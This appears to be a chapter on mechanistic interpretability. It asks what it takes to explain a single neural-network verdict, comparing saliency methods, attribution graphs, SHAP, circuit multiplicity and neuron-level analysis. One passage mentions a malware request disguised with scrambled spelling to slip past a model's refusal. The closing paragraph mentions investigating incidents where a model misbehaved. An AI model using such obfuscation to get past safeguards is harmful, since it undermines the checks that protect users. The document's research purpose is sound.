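Hodgkin and Huxley's point about equations of a different form also applies to the "either" network, which computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). A second network computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

For all inputs between 0 and 1, the two give the same score. At (1, 1) they reach it in different ways:

| At (1, 1) | Original "either" | Second version |
|---|---|---|
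| Hidden units | 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Score and verdict | 1 − 0 = 1, yes | 2 − 1 = 1, yes |
| After setting the first unit to 0 | 1, yes | −1, no |
| After setting the second unit to 0 | (no second unit) | 2, yes |

The original version starts from a score of 1, which its one hidden unit can lower, but the inputs here keep that unit inactive. In the second version, both units are active, and one subtracts from what the other contributes.

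Salmon's older idea of a mark helps trace the difference. If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.9, the sum inside the original's hidden unit rises from −1 to −0.9, but the unit stays at 0 and the change goes no further. In the second version, the hidden units drop to 1.9 and 0.9, and the two changes cancel in the score. The gradient is (0, 0) in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the change stopped or cancelled.

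Removing single features also gives (0, 0) for both versions, and Integrated Gradients and single-baseline Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5) for both. All these methods are implementation-invariant, and no refinement that keeps this property could distinguish the two versions. Sufficient sets and counterfactual explanations can't distinguish them either, which isn't a flaw when the question is only how the verdict depends on the input.

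Some methods also use a network's internal values, so this argument doesn't cover them. But a method can be sensitive to the parts of a network without describing them. Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) for the original version of "either" and (1, 1) for the second. It also gives (1, 1) for the "both" network, which has a single hidden unit and computes a different function, so (1, 1) alone doesn't show how many units were active or what they did. DeepLIFT can also depend on the implementation, but its simplest rule gives (0.5, 0.5) for both versions of "either".

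### Which parts belong to the mechanism

A large network has millions of units, and most of them may have had nothing to do with a particular verdict. Biologists have the same problem with cells. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, discuss a test that Craver proposed in 2007, called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism of some behaviour if

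- it is a part of the system,
- some change to the component changes the behaviour, and
- some change to the behaviour changes the component.

The silent unit in the original "either" network passes. Setting it to 0 at (1, 1) has no effect, because it is already at 0, but setting it to 1 lowers the score to 0 and changes the verdict to "no". Changing the inputs to (0, 0) raises the unit from 0 to 1. So the verdict depends on this unit staying at 0, and a developer who tested units only by switching them off would miss this dependence.

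Critics objected to the third condition on the grounds that a system's behaviour is made up of what its parts do, so it can't also be a separate cause that acts on them. Craver and colleagues replied by refining the experiments and describing components as whatever lies causally between the input and the output. Baumgartner and Casini criticise the revised account as well in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. The dispute makes little practical difference for networks, where a researcher can change the input and watch a unit, then set the unit and watch the score. A bigger difficulty is that nearly every unit in a densely connected network lies between the input and the score, so the researcher must also test whether a given unit made a difference to this verdict.

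### Seven requirements for one verdict

The philosophers' examples are behaviours that recur, such as nerve signals. Applied to a single verdict, their standards come to seven requirements:

1. The explanandum must be exact. It could be the verdict, the score, or the choice of one class over a particular foil.
2. The parts must be real parts of the model, such as units, connections or patterns of activity across units.
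3. The account must describe what each part does, without filler terms.
4. The steps must lead from the input to the verdict without a gap.
5. Interventions on the parts must have the effects that the account predicts.
6. The account must leave out whatever made no difference to the explanandum.
7. The account must state the range of inputs for which it holds.

For the second version of "either", a short explanation meets all of these requirements. At (1, 1), the first hidden unit adds the inputs and gets 2, the second measures how far their sum exceeds 1 and gets 1, and the output subtracts the second from the first to give a score of 1. This explanation correctly predicts that removing the first unit changes the score to −1 and that removing only the second changes it to 2. It holds for inputs between 0 and 1.

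An account of the verdict instead can be shorter. The first unit reached 2, and the second can never subtract more than 1, so the score had to exceed 0.5. The account can leave out the second unit's actual value because it made no difference to the "yes". Which details are irrelevant therefore depends on how precisely someone has stated what is to be explained.

Craver includes the last requirement because a mechanistic explanation must also cover unusual conditions. For example, an explanation of the action potential should cover what happens when a poison blocks the sodium channels. For a network, the range of inputs also determines which mechanisms count as rivals. At (−1, 0) the original "either" scores −1 and the second version scores 0, so anyone allowed to try negative inputs could tell the two apart by their outputs.

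Real parts are easy to find in a network with two hidden units. In a large network, the useful parts are often patterns spread over many units, which researchers have to propose before they can test. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares these patterns to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before discovering. Such a pattern could turn out to be fictional, like Hodgkin and Huxley's moving particles. For a part to count as real, Craver asks that scientists be able to detect it by several independent methods and use it to change other parts.

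Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three criteria to replace the filler term "represents". To establish that a pattern of activity represents a watermark, for example, researchers need to show three things that a heat map over the watermark's pixels does not show. The pattern must carry information about whether a watermark is present. Removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Inserting the pattern while the model processes a picture without a watermark must make the model more likely to treat the picture as if it had one.

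### Other lists of conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. It must be model-level, explaining the network rather than a larger system built around it; ontic, referring to real entities; causal-mechanistic, giving a continuous chain of steps; and falsifiable.

Most of this agrees with the seven requirements, but an account that meets the model-level condition may not explain the verdict. If a bank's software applies a cut-off or an extra rule after the network produces its score, an account of the network explains the score but not the refusal.

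Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's at each layer. The formula of the original "either" is behaviourally faithful to the second version, at least for inputs between 0 and 1, but not explanatorily faithful to it. Explanatory faithfulness is much closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness than the tests that compare scores are. But a printout of every value in the network would match perfectly and explain very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations that also compress, and for a single verdict the sixth requirement provides much of that compression.

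Kästner and Crook want to know how a system's components work together across all its behaviour, since people need that knowledge to predict how it will respond to new inputs and to judge whether it is safe. Explaining a single verdict requires less, because the explanation can leave out parts that matter only on other inputs. For example, an account of CLIP's mistake with the apple could ignore whatever the model uses to tell cats from dogs.

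Rabiza describes how researchers can look for the parts. Decomposition breaks the task into smaller ones, localisation finds the component that performs each of them, and recomposition builds a working model from the results. For the second version of "either", the smaller tasks are adding the inputs and measuring the excess over 1, and each has its own unit. Recomposition is a weaker check if researchers compare only outputs, because rebuilding the second version with the original's formula would reproduce every score with the wrong mechanism.

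### Attention weights and surgical interventions

Attention weights look like a better candidate than input attributions because they are real parts of the model, but two 2019 studies cast doubt on whether they explain a language model's verdicts. Jain and Wallace scrambled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and often got the same output. Serrano and Smith found that they could set many of the weights to zero, in some cases more than 90 per cent, without affecting performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of the tasks were so easy that the models didn't need attention, and that it makes little sense to alter the weights while leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged.

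In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) use Woodward's account of intervention to argue that a causal explanation requires surgical interventions, which change one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant. Attention is only one layer of a network, and its effects are bound up with those of the layers before it. They conclude that changing attention weights can't be surgical, and that the weights can't provide causal explanations. They advise researchers to look for non-causal explanations instead.

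The paper is right to demand surgical interventions, but it applies the demand too strictly. In one of its diagrams, a variable D affects H only through other variables. The paper says this relationship isn't open to surgical intervention because nobody can hold all of those variables fixed and still change H. Woodward doesn't require holding them fixed. The intervention has to leave other causes alone, but its effect may pass through any number of steps. Otherwise a light switch couldn't cause a lamp to go on, since it works through the wires. In the networks the paper discusses, attention is the final layer, so software can hold every earlier value fixed and change only the attention weights.

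A small example shows what such an intervention can reveal. A network computes one number for each of two words, and its score is the attention-weighted average of these numbers. The verdict is "yes" if the score is above 0.5.

| Numbers for the two words | Score with weights (0.9, 0.1) | Score with weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.9, yes | 0.1, no |
| 1 and 1 | 1, yes | 1, yes |

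In the first row the weights helped to cause the verdict, and in the second they made no difference. So when Jain and Wallace scrambled the weights without effect, they may have correctly found that the weights made no difference to those verdicts. But the weights are the same in both rows, so someone who saw only (0.9, 0.1) couldn't tell the two cases apart. Grimsley and colleagues are right that attention weights alone don't explain a verdict. To meet the fourth requirement, an account would also need the numbers being weighted and the steps that produced them from the text.

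### Is a saliency map a sketch of a mechanism?

A defender of saliency maps could say that a map is a sketch of a mechanism, and that sketches are respectable in science. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the process takes place and where the energy comes from, but it had no step that puts the amino acids in order. Machamer and colleagues call it an incomplete sketch, and biologists later supplied the missing step.

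Unlike Zamecnik's diagram, an attribution over inputs contains no parts or steps. It links the input to the score without describing anything in between, and Craver puts models of that kind at the very end of the scale, as complete black boxes. If the map is correct, it shows where in the input the process starts, which is useful to someone about to look for the rest of the mechanism. In the CLIP case, a highlighted label would be a good reason to look for units that respond to text.

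Rabiza's view is more favourable but compatible with this. Rabiza writes that saliency methods alone may not give complete mechanistic explanations, but that they help researchers break a network down into parts. Rabiza's examples include images of what the units in each layer respond to, which go well beyond a map of the input. Researchers can also apply attribution methods to internal units. In the second "either" network, removing one of the two hidden units lowers the score by 2, and removing the other instead raises it by 1. These numbers concern parts of the model. A list of them could reasonably count as a sketch, though it leaves out what each unit does and how the units connect.

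### Does one verdict need a mechanism?

Someone who wants to know about her own loan may not need to know about hidden units. Craver allows for this by calling an explanation "pragmatically complete" when it has all the detail its audience needs. Kästner and Crook also accept that some existing methods are enough to explain particular instances of a system's behaviour. Craver's discussion of Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from water into glass, suggests when such explanations are enough. The law explains why a beam bent by this angle and not another, but not why light bends at all.

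An applicant who asks what would have changed her verdict is in the first position. However she fills in the form, the two versions of "either" give the same verdict, so she doesn't need to know which one the bank uses. The objection is correct about her question, but it doesn't justify the attribution (0.5, 0.5), which also fails to answer that question.

Some questions about a single verdict can't be answered without knowing the mechanism. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model refused an applicant by first estimating her nationality from her postcode. Another model could, in principle, compute the same scores from a table of past defaults for each postcode, without estimating nationality. An implementation-invariant method would give her postcode the same attribution in both models, so the auditor would have to look inside them to find out which one had estimated her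 nationality.

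## How far current circuit analyses meet that standard

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for a hidden intermediate step in a language model. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, continues with "Austin". The model may get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it may have learned from similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". The output alone can't show which route the model took.

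*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both routes. The evidence comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that lead from one prompt to one output. The graph is an attempt to describe the mechanism behind a single verdict.

### Making the graph for "Austin"

A language model of this type reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and layers of neurons process the information at each position. Neurons are hard to use in an explanation because many are active on inputs that seem unrelated. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces them with parts that are easier to label.

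These circuit analyses use a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers. Each of its units, called features, reads the model's internal state at one layer and can help reproduce the neuron output at that layer and every later one. Training penalises both errors and activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

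The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features don't reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

Freezing attention also makes the effects of features on one another linear. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

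A(s → t) = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of s, and wₛₜ is how much each unit of that activity adds to t's input. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active only if the total passes a threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths, and by default keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of that influence. This typically removes nine nodes in ten. People then label each remaining feature by reading text on which it is active, and group features with similar roles.

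In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin".

Because the graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave words that weren't capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

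The California swap is the strongest evidence for the two-step route. If the model had only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California in the intermediate step shouldn't change its answer to Sacramento. But the swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much came through the memorised link.

### How much the graphs cover

Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage mostly on a smaller, 18-layer research model. When they replaced its neurons with features and added no corrections, the resulting copy's most likely next token matched the original's in about half the cases, excluding easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

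Error nodes also show how much is missing from a particular graph. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error nodes. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit when some of an important node's inputs are explained, was 0.80.

Pruning lowers the lenient score further. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes 0.70, and one with 27 nodes 0.58. Diagrams simple enough to understand at a glance leave out still more, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score them.

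Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their impression, not a measured success rate. They chose their published cases from the successes and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Checking the graph against the seven requirements

**An exact explanandum.** The graph does well on this criterion because it concerns one token at one position. It can also help explain why the model chose that token over a foil. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", in the 18-layer model's graph, a path from "sport" raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another path, from "Michael Jordan", raises the score of basketball and lowers that of football. So "sport" helps explain why the model named a sport, and "Michael Jordan" explains why it chose basketball rather than football.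 In the Dallas graph, "capital" and "Texas" play roles similar to those of "sport" and "Michael Jordan".

**Real parts.** The features belong to the transcoder, not Haiku, so they meet this requirement only indirectly. Changing Haiku's internal state along the "Texas" features changes its answer, which suggests they correspond to something real. But the transcoder may organise the computation differently from Haiku. On a prompt that pairs Copenhagen with Denmark, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features and hid that interaction.

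**What each part does.** "Say a capital" is better than a filler term because it describes an effect that researchers can test, but the labels are still rough. Ameisen and colleagues could check some of them exactly by running Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled several features when they had only examples of text to go on. For instance, a feature they thought detected any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for vaguer topics are probably less accurate.

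**No gaps.** Frozen attention leaves a gap in every graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model drew on that word, which was probably because it also followed "Aunt". The Dallas graph likewise traces what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. Error nodes leave other gaps. In a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

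The Dallas intervention tests came out as the graph predicted, but some of those predictions were almost certain to hold. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature reduces the features it feeds directly almost by definition. Effects further along the path, especially on the output, are the real test. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, and they usually picked the range of layers where this worked best.

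Finer predictions are less reliable. Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. In a broader test, the copy and the original responded similarly to a disturbance when compared one layer later, but much less similarly many layers later.

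Pruning helps the graphs leave out what made no difference by removing weak influences, but the graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter a great deal. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires explaining why those features stayed off. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, researchers would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

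**A stated range.** The error nodes and attention patterns come from one prompt, so strictly the graph describes only that prompt. The Oakland graph has the same structure, and swapping in other places also worked, though places that weren't American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. These results suggest a more general mechanism, but nobody has established which prompts it covers.

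The graph therefore shows a plausible intermediate step, and experiments support it. An auditor could use this evidence to establish whether a "Texas" step could affect the answer, but not to rule out every other influence.

### From scores to a mechanism

The strength of each connection in an attribution graph is an activity multiplied by a rate of change, which is the same arithmetic as multiplying an input by a gradient. So it is fair to ask whether the graph is just a saliency map of the network's internal activity.

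Applying the method to the small networks shows the difference. At (1, 1), with constants as separate nodes, the connections are:

| Network | Into the hidden units | Into the score |
|---|---|---|
| Original "either" | None shown, because its only unit is inactive | 1 from a constant |
| Second version of "either" | Unit 1: 1 from each input. Unit 2: 1 from each input and −1 from a constant | 2 from unit 1, −1 from unit 2 |
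| "Both" | 1 from each input and −1 from a constant | 1 from the unit |

Integrated Gradients gives all three networks the attribution (0.5, 0.5), but each has a different graph. Anyone who has the graph and knows that a unit outputs zero when its total input is negative can work out what happens when x₁ is removed. In "both", the unit's input falls to 0, so the score is 0 and the verdict is "no". In the second version of "either", the units fall to 1 and 0, so the score is still 1 and the verdict is "yes".

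The arithmetic becomes part of a mechanism because the numbers describe connections between parts whose operation is known. The parts form a path, and each step implies a prediction that an experiment could refute. The graph for the original "either" lacks an important part. It contains only a constant, although the verdict depends on the hidden unit staying off.

### SHAP over 116 internal features

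An analysis that scores a model's internal parts must also show a path between them and the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder and breaks a layer's internal state into features.

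They first trained two simple classifiers, a linear model and a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' predictions. To measure causal effects, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

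| Classifier | Correlation of SHAP with size of effect | Correlation of SHAP with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations with size are modest but statistically significant. The correlations with direction are not significant, so the scores did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

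Averaging may explain part of the failure. With a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activity and its average activity. Over many sentences, positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the sign of what remains may be mostly due to chance. The linear classifier's own weights correlated with direction at 0.410. SHAP values for individual sentences also did better than averaged ones. For features active in the sentence, their average correlation with direction was 0.144 with the linear classifier and 0.094 with the neural network. These per-sentence correlations are the most relevant to a single verdict, and they are still low.

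SHAP may not be the only cause of the failure, because it explained the classifiers while the experiment measured GPT-2. The classifiers were right only about three quarters of the time, and they might rely on a feature that has no effect on GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful". The result is strong evidence against using a separate classifier to decide which features matter to a model, but weaker evidence about SHAP applied directly to the model's own output.

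The study also gives reason to doubt that methods can be trusted because they agree. On the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects. The methods were again worse at detecting absence. The scores identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792 when the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, but 0.520 when they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, where guessing gives 0.5.

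### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when an explanation passes its tests, different explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

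They searched in two ways. The first search started from the network and looked for circuits that gave the right output for every input when everything else was removed, then for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The second started from an algorithm made of logic gates and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing the neurons' values with values from another input and checking that the output changed as it would in the algorithm.

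The network contained 85 perfect circuits, each with about 536 consistent readings on average. The other search was limited to two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

A network with two hidden units shows how competing interpretations can arise. Unit 1 computes x₁ + x₂, unit 2 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), and the score is three times unit 1 minus four times unit 2.

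| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0, no |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1, yes |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0, no |

We can read unit 1 as detecting "at least one" and unit 2 as detecting "both", so the network returns "yes" when unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. But if we set the threshold for "on" higher for unit 1 and lower for unit 2, then unit 1 detects "both", unit 2 detects "at least one", and the network returns "yes" when unit 2 is on and unit 1 is off. Both readings give the right verdict for every input.

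An intervention separates them. At (1, 0), replacing unit 1's value with its value from (0, 0) lowers the score to −2 and changes the verdict to "no". If unit 1 detected "both", the replacement would change nothing, because the detector would be off for (1, 0) and (0, 0). Interventions can therefore rule out some rival readings, but the 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had all passed tests of this kind.

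Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

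These numbers partly reflect how weak the tests are. A circuit that works alone is enough for the behaviour, but the full network may not rely on it. Two such circuits need not conflict, just as {1} and {2} are both sufficient sets for "either". Describing neurons as logic gates also creates ambiguity, because it requires choosing where to draw a line. "Unit 1 adds the inputs" is true in the example above and requires no such choice. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks are very different from language models, but they reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

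One reply is that a model's behavior may have more than one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. People who want an explanation only to predict or control a model may not need a unique one.

That reply works for some purposes. An engineer who wants to change "Austin" to "Sacramento" can use any account that tells her how. But Méloux and colleagues held the question and the standard fixed, so the reply isn't the familiar point that different explanations answer different questions. An auditor who asks whether a model estimated an applicant's nationality can't accept both a circuit in which it did and one in which it didn't. To choose between them, she needs an intervention for which they predict different results.

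### Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

Replacing a neuron's value with its value from another input is a test inspired by the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

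This standard is too permissive without limits on the mapping. Suppose a hidden layer only copies x₁ and x₂, and later layers compute "exclusive or" in some unknown way. Someone could claim that the hidden layer already computes "at least one" and "both" by mapping the copied values (0, 0) to "neither is true", (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "only 'at least one' is true", and (1, 1) to "both are true".

To test the claim fully, she must also turn "at least one" off while "both" stays on, a combination no input produces. The algorithm returns "no" for that combination, so she assigns it to any unused internal state for which the network also returns "no". Every intervention now gives the predicted result, even though the layer computes neither variable and her mapping computes both. She could fit many other algorithms for "exclusive or" to the same layer in the same way.

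Researchers can prevent the trick by allowing only simple mappings, such as one neuron or one direction in the network's internal space for each variable. The Dallas experiment has such a limit, because each feature always changes the model's state in the same directions. Its result is therefore more convincing than a match found by searching through arbitrary mappings. However, a strict limit will miss any variable that a model stores in a complicated form.

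Simple mappings don't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues linked each variable to its own group of neurons and still found 159 matches. They suggest using more of the original theory, which requires an explanation to account for every internal state and justify any omissions. This would exclude explanations that ignore working parts of the network, but it wouldn't by itself limit how complicated the mapping can be.

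### Are neurons the real parts?

Many of these difficulties come from explaining a model through a substitute. Researchers turned to substitutes largely because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks have more concepts than neurons and so spread unrelated concepts across the same neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake and that people can study the neurons directly.

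Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the best-known example of superposition, in which an image network seemed to spread a car detector over several dog neurons. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it, because no later neuron reassembles the car detector. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent of cases had one main function and another 7 per cent had two related ones. Neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs have often just expanded from one input to related ones. One first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

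Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single function and on how much weak activity one includes. This matters because a generous reader can find a common theme in almost any list of texts.

Looking at what neurons do to the output is a better test, because that effect is what matters for explaining a single verdict. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, took this approach and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but it adds "John" in both cases.

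Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. Researchers have also traced questions about cities, states and capitals through neurons without using a transcoder, and changed the answers by steering small groups of those neurons. Finding a similar intermediate step with two different methods is a good reason to think the step is real.

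The remaining problem is how many neurons an explanation would need. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one Qwen model. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

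*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

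This shows that readable parts don't guarantee a short explanation. It doesn't refute Cammarata, because a neuron can have one clear function even if the model needs thousands of others. Tigges and colleagues' model kept 320 neurons in each layer for every token, whereas Haiku's transcoder used about 235 features in total. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, and only some of those neurons would matter to any one verdict. Still, researchers seem to have to choose between more parts that certainly belong to the model and fewer that may not.

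Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Another is the need to investigate particular incidents in which a model did something it shouldn't have. These investigations often depend on finding which factors drove one decision. An investigator can test a suspected factor by changing it and rerunning the model, even without understanding everything else the model does.
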